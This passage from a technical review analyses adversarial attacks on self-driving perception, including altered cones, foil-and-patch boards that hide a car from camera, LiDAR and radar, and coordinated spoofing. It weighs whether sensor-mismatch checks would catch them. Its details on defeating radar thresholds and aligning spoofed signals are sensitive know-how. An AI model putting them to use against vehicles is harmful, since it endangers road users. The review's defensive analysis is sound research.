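The miniature test is the only one of these experiments that recorded a printed object with both kinds of sensor. At full scale, the tested positions would all fit in a square 40 centimetres wide, about 3 metres from the sensors. At that distance, a car travelling at 40 km/h would be too close to stop, so the test doesn't cover the distances at which detection could prevent a crash.

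The scale also makes the LiDAR result hard to interpret. If the 2-centimetre limit was scaled down with the cone, the miniature's vertices moved at most 3 millimetres along each axis. That is far less than a typical LiDAR's ranging error, so the LiDAR is unlikely to have recorded the individual dents. In their defence experiments, the team counted a normal object as detected if either network found it. If they did the same here, the 19 detections don't prove that the LiDAR network could detect even the normal cone at this scale.

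In the simulated crash test, Apollo drove a car at 30 km/h along a single lane towards the altered cone and hit it in all 100 runs. With a normal cone, it stopped every time. The logs show that both networks had already missed the altered cone in every frame before fusion combined their results. The runs differed only slightly, in the car's path and in message timing, so they amount to one scenario repeated 100 times.

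*Demo*, by Cao, Wang and colleagues, presented the attack at a 2022 workshop with the same three kinds of evidence: the full-size cube, miniature objects and simulated driving. Nobody appears to have published a full-size test in which a camera and a LiDAR on the same car record one of these objects together.

### Why the two sensors agree

In the digital tests, an attack counted as successful only if both the camera network and the LiDAR network missed the object. Cao and colleagues chose this strict rule so that the result would hold however the fusion software combined the two networks' lists of detected objects. In every successful attack, the object appears in neither list, so a comparison of object boxes would find no unpaired box to flag.

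This conclusion depends on the detector using the networks that the attacker targeted, because different networks might still detect the object. Toy cars designed to fool one pair of networks also fooled the others in about 75% of attacks. In the rest, at least one network detected the toy car, and if only one did, the comparison would have shown a mismatch.

A comparison of raw geometry would detect even less. The LiDAR measures the correct distance to a real surface, and the camera records the same surface, including its dents, so stereo depth and LiDAR depth should agree as well as they do for any other object. Even if only one sensor recorded the dents, they would be too small for Zhang's check to flag. At 7 metres, with the cameras from the earlier calculations, a 2-centimetre change in depth shifts the disparity by 0.16 pixels, and the check tolerates 3 pixels.

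In these attacks, then, the sensor data is true. The error comes later, when both networks fail to recognize the object as an obstacle.

It is harder to predict whether a detector that compares learned features would catch the attack. The altered shape changes both the camera and LiDAR features from those of a normal cone, but not necessarily in corresponding ways. The features agree if both resemble those of empty road, but the detector might find a mismatch if the camera features resemble those of a bush while the LiDAR features resemble those of road. A single cone would barely change features that summarize the whole scene.

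An attacker who knew about the detector could add its score to the search. A small change in shape, $\Delta\theta$, alters the image by $J_c\,\Delta\theta$ and the point cloud by $J_l\,\Delta\theta$, where the matrices $J_c$ and $J_l$ describe how each sensor's data respond to the shape. Using the matrices $A$ and $B$ from the joint digital attack, the difference between the features changes by

$$\Delta e \approx (A J_c - B J_l)\,\Delta\theta.$$

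A single $\Delta\theta$ determines the changes in both the camera and LiDAR data. This makes cancellation harder than in a digital attack but does not rule it out. A mesh with 162 vertices has 486 coordinates. If the detector compares 256 numbers, at least 230 independent ways of changing the shape leave the difference unchanged to a first approximation. Some of these may also hide the object, but no experiment has tested this. A detector that compares features at every position in a grid would leave the attacker much less freedom.

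### LiDAR points that no box explains

The altered cone still reflects laser pulses, so its points remain in the point cloud even though the LiDAR network doesn't report an object there. Software could look for solid-looking clusters above the road that don't match any object the perception system has detected. This check wouldn't need the camera.

An object at short range should return plenty of points. KITTI's LiDAR measures about every 0.2° horizontally, with beams roughly 0.4° apart vertically. A cone 1 metre tall and half a metre wide at the base would return around 200 points at 7 metres and about 11 at 30 metres. Dents of 2 centimetres could not remove many of these points.

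The difficulty is false alarms. In the nuScenes counts, the camera and LiDAR networks both missed nearly a third of the labelled objects, and bushes, kerbs and exhaust fumes can also produce points outside every box.

A narrower check could work better. Within 10 metres, both networks missed only 5.2% of labelled objects, and the software could ignore everything outside the car's intended path. It might also require a cluster to persist over several scans and be too tall for the car to drive over safely. The check would then be a simple obstacle detector that doesn't need to identify the obstacle. Low objects could still fall below the height limit, and infrared-absorbing fabric could remove the points altogether.

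Adding this check would improve protection against objects like the MSF-ADV cone, but the improvement would not come from the mismatch detector. A test should report alarms from the check and the detector separately.

### What the defence tests covered

Cao and colleagues tested several defences, none of which compared the two sensors. Median smoothing, which replaces each pixel or LiDAR point with the median of its neighbourhood, did best. It reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without affecting detection of the normal cone. They also tried storing the data with less precision, compressing the images, and passing the images through a network trained to reconstruct normal ones. At strong settings, the detection networks tended to miss normal cones as well.

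Retraining YOLOv3 on data that included altered objects cut the attack's success rate for the bench to 69%. Adversarial training, which creates new attacks during training, left it at 95%, probably because each attack got only two optimization steps. The attackers didn't adapt to any of the input-processing defences, so the 66% success rate might be higher if they did.

The attack assumes white-box access, and the attacker collects images and LiDAR scans of the target road beforehand. The networks date from 2021 or earlier. Both driving systems used fixed rules to combine separate lists of detections, and the team left learned fusion to future work.

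### Coloured objects on a car's roof

Two other studies from 2021 did attack learned fusion. Both placed an object on a car's roof to hide the car from the detector, changed the object's colours as well as its shape, and designed one object to work on many cars. Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues attacked Frustum-PointNet and EPNet on KITTI (*Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, 2021). Tu, Li and colleagues attacked the MMF network on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger dataset recorded in North American cities (*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, 2021).

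The table shows the share of previously detected cars that each network missed when the object was on the roof. The unoptimized object was a grey sphere for the first two networks and a random shape with random colours for MMF.

| Object designed to affect | Frustum-PointNet | EPNet | MMF, KITTI | MMF, XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unoptimized) | 24.4% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| LiDAR data | 34.2% | 5.9% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
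| Image | 42.8% | 48.6% | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Both | 55.6% | 63.2% | 32.8% | 43.2% |

For EPNet and MMF, most of the effect came from the image. Objects designed to affect only the LiDAR data hid only a few more cars than unoptimized objects did.

Success here required less than in MSF-ADV, because the fused output had to miss the car but separate camera and LiDAR networks did not both have to miss it. This matters for a mismatch detector because, if the LiDAR points still look like a car, a LiDAR-only network could find it and produce a box with no matching camera box. An attacker would then need a shape that also fools the LiDAR network. Tu and colleagues report that an earlier attack of this kind hid 31.9% of cars from a LiDAR-only network on KITTI and 23.8% on XENITH.

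The system still roughly located some of the cars counted as hidden. Both studies counted a car as detected only if the predicted box overlapped the true one by more than 70%, and an object on the roof can distort the box without making the car disappear. Frustum-PointNet treats every region proposed by its camera network as containing a car, so it usually reports a box. Even the grey sphere made it miss 24% of cars by this measure. A mismatch detector with a looser overlap rule would still pair many of these boxes and raise no alarm for those cars.

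Colour also gives an attacker more freedom to evade a mismatch detector. The mesh that Tu and colleagues used has 486 vertex coordinates but 24,000 colour values. An attacker could choose a shape that fools the LiDAR network, then adjust the colours to make the camera features consistent with the LiDAR features again, as long as the camera network still misses the car.

The rooftop object also sometimes caused an appearing attack, in which the network reports a vehicle that isn't there. This happened in 4.4% of attacks on KITTI and 11.8% on XENITH. MMF attaches image features to LiDAR points, and a point far behind the object can project to almost the same pixel as the object. Strong features from the object can then spread to these distant points and produce a false vehicle. Because this error comes from the fusion step, separate camera and LiDAR networks might both correctly report nothing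 at that location. A mismatch detector would have to include the fused output in its comparison to catch it.

Adversarial training worked much better for MMF than it had for YOLOv3 in the MSF-ADV tests. Combined with layers that suppress noise in the image features, it cut the share of hidden cars on XENITH from 43.2% to 3.6%. The share of attacks that created false vehicles fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Tu and colleagues explain that these errors also come from mistaken links between pixels and distant points, and warn that the defence may not generalize to other kinds of attack.

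Neither team built its rooftop object. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) therefore dispute the description "physically realizable" in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, and they consider the objects hard to make and impractical to mount on a car. *SABER* (2025) adds that such attacks alter the vehicle's shape and cover only single views.

Wei and colleagues tested a real object, but with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera rather than a LiDAR. They cut patches from a white insulating material and attached them to people, so that the patch's outline appeared in both cameras' images. The patches fooled both person detectors in tests with different distances, angles and postures. This supports the idea that one physical shape can mislead two kinds of sensor at once. However, a thermal camera also produces a flat image, so the result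 provides little evidence about the distances a LiDAR measures.

### Tests on newer fusion networks

Two simulation studies from November 2026 update the attack. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) inserted traffic cones into nuScenes recordings and attacked two learned fusion networks, DeepInteraction and the MIT version of BEVFusion. They also adapted MSF-ADV to these networks. The adapted attack hid the cone from DeepInteraction in 72.5% of cases but from BEVFusion in 3.0%.

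The second figure is weak evidence that newer networks resist this kind of attack. The adapted version used one shape for every scene, whereas the original designed a new shape for each. The study's own method also used one cone for every scene, and it hid the cone from BEVFusion in 60.2% of cases by changing only its shape and in 80.7% by changing its shape and colour. BEVFusion is therefore vulnerable to altered shapes, and the second figure is probably low because the adapted version's search didn't find a good one.

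The baseline also favoured the attacker somewhat, because BEVFusion's average confidence score for the normal cone was only 0.44, and Cui and colleagues counted a cone as hidden when its score fell below 0.3. They used only the 40% of test placements at which the two fusion networks and a third, camera-only network had all detected the normal cone.

A simulation can easily exaggerate an attack if it leaves the object out of earlier LiDAR scans. Both fusion networks combine the current scan with nine or ten earlier ones. When the team added the normal cone only to the current scan, BEVFusion's average score for it dropped from 0.44 to 0.33 without any attack. They therefore simulated the cone separately in every scan, from the car's position at the time. A test of a mismatch detector should do the same, because an object missing from earlier scans might itself cause a mismatch.

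Cui and colleagues got the most useful result for mismatch detection by combining one sensor's data for the altered cone with the other sensor's data for the normal cone, a pairing no real object could produce. They then counted how often the fusion network still failed to detect the cone.

| Data from the altered cone | Hidden from DeepInteraction | Hidden from BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 181 of 181 | 44 of 180 |
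| LiDAR only | 51 of 181 | 116 of 180 |
| Both | 181 of 181 | 148 of 180 |

DeepInteraction missed the cone every time the image changed, even with normal LiDAR data. BEVFusion depended more on the LiDAR. An attacker can therefore hide an object from a fusion network mainly by attacking the sensor the network relies on most, and the other sensor's data may still be good enough for a separate network to detect the object. The study didn't run separate camera and LiDAR networks, so it provides no measure of how often their boxes would have disagreed.

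*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering this, and its attack doesn't need white-box access, only the boxes and confidence scores the detectors return. A language model edits text descriptions of a pedestrian, and another program turns each description into a 3D figure. For each of 50 nuScenes frames, the search made 800 queries to the camera network YOLOv10x and the fusion network MambaFusion. The figures stood 5 to 15 metres ahead and faced four different directions.

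The camera network missed the optimized figures in 68% of trials, the fusion network in 96%, and both in 64%. The figures also worked unchanged on the PKU version of BEVFusion, where both networks missed them in 66% of trials. The study's comparison with MSF-ADV is unreliable because it lists a higher success rate for fooling both networks (20.9%) than for fooling the camera network (18.6%).

The figures for the optimized pedestrians also show how often the two networks disagreed. If both missed the pedestrian in 64% of trials, only the camera network missed it in 4% and only the fusion network missed it in 32%, so exactly one network detected it in 36%. The same calculation gives 23% for ordinary generated pedestrians. Comparing the two networks' boxes would produce somewhat more mismatches under attack, but the difference is too small to tell an altered pedestrian from an ordinary one by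 a single unpaired box.

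## Check whether radar restores the disagreement

A single object can fool a camera and a LiDAR without making them disagree, because both record light from the same surface. Car radar commonly uses 77-gigahertz radio waves, which are about 4 millimetres long. Their echo depends on the surface's material and angle but not its colour. An object designed to fool the other two sensors might therefore still produce a normal radar detection, which would conflict with the empty road reported by the camera and LiDAR networks.

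Cao and colleagues raised the possibility of using radar when they presented MSF-ADV. They thought it could make the attack harder but not defeat it, because an object's shape also affects radar data. UC San Diego's *Team Develops New Attacker Device to Improve Autonomous Car Safety*, which covers an attack on radar, instead mentions cameras and LiDAR as possible backups for radar.

Some evidence suggests that radar can restore the disagreement. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a rooftop object designed to attack camera–LiDAR fusion in 100 KITTI scenes. The camera network detected the car in 1% of cases, the LiDAR network in 51% and the radar in 100%. Comparing camera and radar detections would have revealed a mismatch almost every time. But this object was not designed to affect radar, and the team went on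 to build one that was.

### The radar's detection threshold

A Fourier transform splits the radar's beat signal into frequencies, and an object appears as a peak in power at the frequency that corresponds to its distance. Noise also produces peaks, so the software keeps only those above a threshold, which it usually sets by constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection.

In a common version of CFAR, the software measures the power $P_i$ at $n$ neighbouring distances and calculates the threshold

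$$T=\kappa\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i,\qquad \kappa=n\big(p^{-1/n}-1\big),$$

where $p$ is the accepted chance that noise alone exceeds $T$. The formula for $\kappa$ assumes that noise power follows an exponential distribution. With 16 neighbours and a chance of 1 in 10,000, $\kappa$ is about 12.5, so an object has to return 12.5 times the average background power.

An attacker can therefore hide the car by weakening its echo, without eliminating it. If the echo is 100 times as strong as the background, removing 88% of its power is enough. A lower threshold would make this harder, but Zhu and colleagues point out that trees, buildings and lamp posts would then cause many false alarms.

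### Deflecting the radar signal

Smooth metal reflects radio waves much as a mirror reflects light, and almost nothing passes through it. A sheet of foil between the radar and a car blocks part of the signal, and if the foil is at an angle, it sends that part away from the receiver. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *TileMask*, model the amplitude that returns as

$$A_r=\epsilon A_i\,e^{-\theta^2/2\sigma^2},$$

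where $A_i$ is the transmitted amplitude and $\theta$ the angle between the strongest reflection and the direction back to the radar. The constant $\epsilon$ depends on the material and area, and $\sigma$ on how widely the material scatters the signal. Turning a flat sheet by 15° turns the reflection by 30°. If $\sigma$ were 10°, the returning amplitude would fall to about 1% of its value for a sheet facing the radar.

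The foil doesn't have to cover the whole car, because a few areas produce much of the echo.

Active attacks transmit their own signal, and as in LiDAR spoofing, a small timing error moves the false object. According to the 2024 study, earlier active attacks needed either sub-nanosecond synchronization or a transmitter at a fixed distance and angle. The researchers who tested those attacks connected the transmitter to the radar with a cable or kept both still. Foil reflects the radar's own signal, so it needs no synchronization.

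This advantage may not last. *mmSpoof* uses a reflecting device to change the distance and speed that a radar measures, without a wired link. *MadRadar* estimates a running radar's settings and can then add, remove or move detected objects.

### One board for three sensors

Each object in the 2024 attack is a piece of cardboard with a colour patch and metal foil. The patch misleads the camera network, and the foil deflects the radar signal. The board misleads the LiDAR network by adding points near the car and blocking some of the points on the car.

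For systems that run a separate detector on each sensor's data, the search minimizes

$$M_c+M_l+M_r+\alpha N+\beta a,$$

where $M_c$, $M_l$ and $M_r$ are the camera, LiDAR and radar scores for the car, $N$ is the number of boards and $a$ their total area. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ favour fewer, smaller boards. Threshold detection gives no confidence score, so Zhu and colleagues constructed one from the power $f(d^*)$ at the car's distance and the threshold $f_t$:

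$$M_r=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,f_t-f(d^*)}}.$$

This equals 0.5 at the threshold and approaches zero as the echo weakens. The search uses white-box access and covers many simulated approach distances and small errors in the boards' positions. It does not penalize a mismatch between the sensors.

For the road test, the team drove a car with a camera, a 32-beam LiDAR and a 77-gigahertz radar towards a black sedan, closing the distance from 30 metres to 5. Two drones held two boards that totalled about a quarter of a square metre, roughly a tenth of the area of the back of a car. In a second version, the boards were on the sedan, disguised as an advertising poster and part of a roof sign. The table shows the share of frames in which each sensor's software detected the sedan.

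| Test | Frames | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boards, before the drone test | 343 | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards on drones | 351 | 4% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| No boards, before the second test | 161 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards on the sedan | 138 | 6% | 1% | 0% | 6–7% |

The attack therefore hid the car from all three sensors in 90% of frames in the drone test. None of them detected it beyond 15 metres. At least one detected it in 5% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, and in 24% between 5 and 10 metres.

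The radar result is striking because the strength of a car's echo is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its distance, making it about 1,300 times as strong at 5 metres as at 30. Stronger echoes from the surroundings would raise the detection threshold, but the study doesn't report how far the car's echo fell below it.

Detection stayed at around 10% when the boards were up to 15 centimetres out of place or turned 12° too far, when another vehicle passed, and when the car approached slightly from the left or right. Speed also made little difference up to 32 km/h, the highest speed tested. However, the drone results come from repeated approaches in only two scenes, and the attackers had designed the boards for those scenes. The tests also did not cover distances beyond 30 metres. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs more than 50 metres just to brake, so it would have to detect the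 sedan from farther away than the tests covered.

Zhu and colleagues then fed the perception results into Apollo's planning software. The car stopped 8 metres short of the sedan without the boards, but hit it in both scenes when they were present. They explain that the few detections came too late and were too scattered for a tracker to accept.

### How much each system relied on radar

The team also simulated attacks on learned fusion, using KITTI scenes with radar signals generated from the LiDAR data. To measure how much a system relied on each sensor, they changed one property of the boards at a time: position for the LiDAR, colour for the camera and angle for the radar. They recorded the largest change each property caused in the system's final confidence, scaled the three values to sum to 1, and averaged each one over the scenes.

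| Fusion system | Car detected under attack | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Box Fusion | Not reported | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | 8% | 0.81 | 0.19 | Not used |
| CRFNet | 4% | Not used | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Radarnet | 2% | 0.90 | Not used | 0.10 |
| LFusion | 0% | Not used | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | 0% | Not used | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | 10% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

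Weighted Box Fusion, which combines boxes from separate detectors, relied on the sensors about equally, while the learned systems mostly depended on one sensor. HD-FPNet uses all three sensors, but radar accounted for only 9% of the measured effect, so installing a radar doesn't guarantee that it can correct the other sensors.

These shares are approximate. In a separate test, moving the boards strongly affected all three sensors' results, so some of the effect credited to the LiDAR may belong to the camera or radar. Still, BEVFusion's heavy reliance on LiDAR fits the experiment by Cui and colleagues, in which altered LiDAR data hid a cone from the model far more often than an altered image did.

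The attacks on learned systems minimized only the final confidence. HD-FPNet's failure therefore doesn't show that a separate radar detector would have missed the car, and comparing that detector's output with HD-FPNet's might have revealed the attack. The road test is stronger evidence against radar as a safeguard because the radar itself failed to detect the car.

### What the sensors could still disagree about

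In 90% of frames in the drone test, none of the three detectors reported the sedan, so comparing object boxes would have found no mismatch over the car. But in 10% of frames, at least one of the LiDAR and camera detectors reported it. Their separate detection rates add up to 11%, so both detected the car in only about 1% of frames, and exactly one did in about 9%.

So nearly every detection was also a disagreement, but almost all of these came in the last 10 metres. Settling the disagreements by majority vote among the three sensors would have given the wrong answer in that 9% of frames, because two detectors missed a car that the third found.

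Comparing raw camera and LiDAR geometry probably wouldn't help, because the boards, like the altered cone, are real surfaces.

The LiDAR and radar data are more likely to disagree. The back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.4 metres tall would return about 450 LiDAR points at 15 metres, assuming the beam spacing used for the cone in the previous section. Boards covering a tenth of that area would leave most of those points in place, so the point cloud would contain a large solid object at a distance where the radar detects nothing.

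That combination also occurs without an attack. Plastic, cardboard and angled surfaces can return weak radar echoes, and CFAR can miss a car next to a truck because the truck's echo raises its background estimate. Whether the comparison is usable depends on how often this happens in ordinary traffic.

The software could also recheck the radar data with a lower threshold wherever the LiDAR shows a large cluster. It would check only a few places, so it could accept a higher false-alarm probability at each. Raising that probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 lowers $\kappa$ from about 12.5 to 5.3. The attacker would then have to weaken the echo by a further factor of 2.3, which might be possible with larger boards.

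The LiDAR-only check for solid clusters that match no detected object should also find the sedan, since its points are still there, so radar isn't essential for finding this trace. Radar would help most if it could reduce that check's false alarms, but a system that required a radar echo before raising an alarm would miss this attack.

Nobody appears to have tested a mismatch detector on these boards. Zhu and colleagues tried only retraining, which made detection depend less on the positions the attack exploits. The car was then detectable in 50% of cases under attack, up from 6%. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, a later paper by Zhang, Liu and colleagues that shares two members with Zhu's team, covers only LiDAR perception. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and list only the 2024 attack as targeting camera, LiDAR and radar together.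 They also identify defences based on consistency between sensors as a research gap.

### When only the camera or the radar is under attack

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* measures the easier case in which one of the two sensors still works. It tests five fusion networks on nuScenes recordings, with eight kinds of image distortion and three kinds of radar error applied to one sensor at a time. The table shows how some of the strongest settings affect four of the networks. It gives the change in average precision for CRN and RADIANT, which detect objects, and the change in average error for the other two, which estimate depth.

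| Network | Vertical motion blur | 70% of radar points removed | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRN | −25% | −3% | −8% |
| RADIANT | −25% | −3% | −4% |
| Cam&mmWave | +412% | +3% | +13% |
| DORN | +333% | +2% | +17% |

Camera attacks did much more damage than radar errors, and moderate ones were often nearly as harmful as the strongest. But a blur across the whole image and a set of missing radar points can't be measured on a common scale, and the radar errors were not optimized to fool the networks. The result also depends on the choice of networks, since all five rely mainly on the camera, whereas RRPN in the earlier table relied almost entirely on radar.

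According to the study, radar attacks had so little effect because the object-detection networks filter the radar data. The networks typically use the image to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal, which removes many false points. But if an attack hides a car from the camera, the same filter can discard the correct radar points on that car. A mismatch detector therefore needs the unfiltered radar data.

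The study outlines such a check. For a radar point that projects to a given pixel, it would compare the distances $d_c$ and $d_r$ estimated from the camera and radar:

$$e=\frac{|d_c-d_r|}{\sigma_c+\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$ are the estimates' uncertainties and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the camera puts a car at 26 metres, give or take 3, and the radar puts it at 20, give or take 0.2, $e$ is about 1.9. An attack that also made the camera estimate less certain, at give or take 8 metres, would lower $e$ to 0.7. The design would therefore monitor each sensor's uncertainty separately as well.

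A large $e$ wouldn't show which sensor was wrong, so the outline adds an optional prediction of the current scene from earlier fused data and the car's own motion. The sensor whose data differed more from the prediction would be more likely to be wrong, and fusion would give it less weight.

The study only sketches this design as future work and did not build or evaluate it. The three-sensor boards would be a hard test, because a radar that reports no point on the car provides no $d_r$ to compare. The prediction might reveal a car that suddenly disappeared, but not one that the boards had hidden from the start.

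## Test two devices working together

A traffic cone or a foil-covered board can mislead several sensors at once because they all measure the same real object. Coordinated spoofing instead uses two devices to imitate an object. One shines light to make the camera detect, say, a pedestrian, while the other sends signals that make the LiDAR record points in the same place. If both work, the camera and LiDAR produce matching evidence of a pedestrian who isn't there.

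Of the physical attacks, using two devices comes closest to the digital joint attack. The attacker chooses a light pattern $\theta_c$ and a LiDAR signal $\theta_l$ separately, and the sensors record $S_c(\theta_c,v)$ and $S_l(\theta_l,v)$. This separate control again makes it possible to cancel a mismatch. But while a real object's image and LiDAR points stay aligned automatically, the attacker has to keep them aligned from the roadside as the car moves.

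### What has to match

- The direction has to match, so that the false points land on the false figure when the software projects them into the image.
- The distance has to match. The LiDAR reports it directly, stereo cameras measure it, and a single camera gives clues such as where the figure's feet meet the road.
- The size has to fit the distance. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away is about 61 pixels tall in the image.
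- The class has to match, because a check of labels would not pair a car in the point cloud with a pedestrian in the image.
- The timing has to match closely enough for the software to pair the altered image with the altered scan.
- The motion has to match over many frames.

Motion is especially demanding because the two devices have to reproduce changes in the camera image and the LiDAR points together. A car travelling at 15 m/s takes 1.3 seconds, or about 13 LiDAR scans, to go from 40 to 20 metres away from a standing pedestrian. In that time, the pedestrian's height in the image doubles. With KITTI's beam spacing, the number of LiDAR points on a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide rises from about 26 to 105.

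Each device also has to work in nearly every frame. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as medium at best if it succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames. If two devices each succeed independently in 90% of frames, both succeed in 81%. In another 18%, exactly one succeeds, so the attack affects only one sensor and creates a mismatch that the detector can check for. Over ten frames, the chance of at least one such mismatch is 86%.

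To line up the two signals, the attacker needs to know something about the car's calibration. *Cross-Modal Phantom* assumes an attacker who doesn't know the perception models' parameters but can estimate the relative positions and angles of the LiDAR and camera. The earlier work it cites, on copying a localization system and on infrared reflections from traffic signs, supports this assumption only indirectly. A related survey by Khan and colleagues assumes only coarse knowledge.

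An attacker may need to know the sensors' positions only roughly. Suppose the sensors are 30 centimetres apart, the false points are 20 metres away and the light falls on a surface 40 metres away. An attacker who lined up the points and the light from the LiDAR's position, ignoring the camera's offset, would misalign them by about 5 pixels. Angles matter more, since an error of half a degree in the LiDAR's orientation shifts the points by 6 pixels at any distance.

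### An alignment budget

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how large these errors could be. Let the phantom be $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead. If the false points are wrong by $\delta X$ sideways, $\delta Z$ in distance and $\delta\psi$ radians in angle, they move relative to the false figure by about

$$\delta u \approx \frac{F}{Z}\,\delta X-\frac{F X}{Z^2}\,\delta Z+F\,\delta\psi.$$

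For a phantom straight ahead, $X$ is zero, so an error in distance changes only the expected size. The table uses a focal length of 720 pixels and a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall.

| Error | Phantom at 20 m | Phantom at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m sideways | 11-pixel shift | 5-pixel shift |
| One 100 ms scan late, driving at 15 m/s | Height of 66 pixels instead of 61 | 32 instead of 31 |
| 50 ms late, driving at 15 m/s | Height of 64 pixels instead of 61 | 31, almost unchanged |
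| One scan late, turning at 5° per second | 6-pixel shift | 6-pixel shift |
| 50 ms late, turning at 5° per second | 3-pixel shift | 3-pixel shift |

A vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres in one scan. This has little effect on whether the boxes match, because a pedestrian's box at 18.5 metres still overlaps one at 20 metres by about 86%.

The sideways error matters much more. At 20 metres, a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide covers 22 pixels, so an 11-pixel shift reduces the overlap between the camera and LiDAR boxes to about a third. A check that requires 50% overlap would not pair them. The boxes for a car 1.8 metres wide would still overlap by 71% after the same shift, so a false car is easier to align than a false pedestrian.

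### Telling an attack from ordinary error

Many of these errors also occur without an attacker. In KITTI, where the LiDAR triggers the cameras, even an object 30° to the side has a timing error of only about 8 milliseconds. If the camera and LiDAR ran independently at ten frames a second, pairing each image with the nearest scan could leave an error of up to 50 milliseconds. Khan and colleagues estimate that a coordinated attacker needs to align the two signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds, so the attack's timing error might be no larger than the car's own.

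*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* warns that widely used datasets are carefully cleaned and don't reflect the noisier data from real vehicles. A detector tuned on KITTI might therefore need a higher alarm threshold on the road, which would also help the attacker.

However, ordinary errors usually affect much of the scene, while the attacker's errors affect only the phantom. A LiDAR that is misaligned by half a degree shifts every object by about 6 pixels. A detector could estimate this common shift from the rest of the scene and subtract it. If most objects are off by 6 pixels and the pedestrian is off by 17, the common shift doesn't explain the remaining 11 pixels.

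A moving object's own speed may explain a shift between the camera and LiDAR. A car crossing the road at 10 m/s moves half a metre in 50 milliseconds, which is 18 pixels at a distance of 20 metres. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves less than 3 pixels in the same time. A shift of 11 pixels would therefore be suspicious for a pedestrian but not for a crossing car.

The size error is harder to use. A pedestrian 1.84 metres tall at 20 metres has the same height in the image as one 1.7 metres tall at 18.5 metres, so a single frame cannot reveal the error.

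Several frames give the detector more evidence than one. Suppose the attacker projects the figure onto a wall 10 metres behind the phantom. The figure on the wall must be 2.1 metres tall to look 1.7 metres tall when the phantom is 40 metres away. If it stays that size, it is only 51 pixels tall in the camera image when the phantom is 20 metres away, and the pedestrian appears to have shrunk by 28 centimetres. *Cross-Modal Phantom* acknowledges that the attacker would have to update the projection continuously to keep the two signals aligned.

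### Light on a surface has the wrong depth

Even perfect alignment in the image leaves a problem with depth. In the scenario that *Cross-Modal Phantom* describes, an infrared laser draws the figure on a real surface, such as the road. If the camera is at height $h$ above a flat road, its line of sight to a point at height $y$ on the phantom reaches the road at distance

$$D=\frac{Z h}{h-y}.$$

If the camera is 1.65 metres above the road and the phantom is 20 metres away, the light for a point 0.5 metres up the phantom has to fall on the road 29 metres from the car. The light for the waist, at a height of 0.9 metres, has to fall 44 metres away, and the light for the shoulders, at a height of 1.4 metres, has to fall 132 metres away. The top of the head is higher than the camera, so no light on a flat road can represent it.

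Stereo cameras would measure the distance to the road behind the phantom, while the LiDAR would report 20 metres. With cameras 54 centimetres apart, the disparities would differ by 6 pixels at half a metre above the road and by 11 pixels at waist height. Only the lowest 25 centimetres of the phantom would fall within Zhang's 3-pixel tolerance. But the roughly 100 false points would make up about 0.5% of the LiDAR points in the camera's view, so, as with the frustum attack, checking each object would be more likely to catch them than averaging over the whole image.

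A vertical surface could show the whole figure, but it would have to be no more than about 3.6 metres behind the phantom to pass the disparity check. If the phantom is in the car's lane, a surface that close behind it would itself be a real obstacle and a reason to brake.

Light aimed directly into the lenses could avoid this problem, since DoubleStar has shown that such light can create a false stereo depth. The attacker would then have to make the readings from two cameras and a LiDAR agree.

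*Cross-Modal Phantom* argues that correctly aligned signals produce features "mathematically indistinguishable from a real object". But its derivation shows only that the false points project onto the right pixels, not that the light looks like a pedestrian or has the right depth.

### What Cross-Modal Phantom tested

The paper, which appeared in April 2026, tests the idea only on recorded data. A script pasted pictures of cars and pedestrians into KITTI images and added matching clusters of points to the LiDAR scans, placing each phantom at a random position 20 to 40 metres ahead. The experiment used no projector, laser or other spoofing hardware, and no mismatch detector.

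An attack counted as a success if the perception network reported an object of the right class at the intended place with a confidence score above 0.5.

| False object | Scenes | Successes | Mean score of successes | Median score of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 (88%) | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 (83%) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| All | 400 | 342 (85.5%) | 0.66 | Not reported |

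The paper's description of these scores as alarmingly high fits the cars better than the pedestrians. Half of the successful false pedestrians scored 0.56 or less, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.56 would cut their success rate to about 42%. The difference in success rate between cars and pedestrians could easily be due to chance.

The pasted pictures were also much more convincing than projected light is likely to be. They came from photographs of real cars and pedestrians, while a projector can only add light to what the camera already records. A detector that compares learned features might find no mismatch between a photo of a real pedestrian and realistic LiDAR points, but find one between those points and a glowing pattern on the road. A mismatch detector could therefore perform worse on this dataset than it would against the physical attack.

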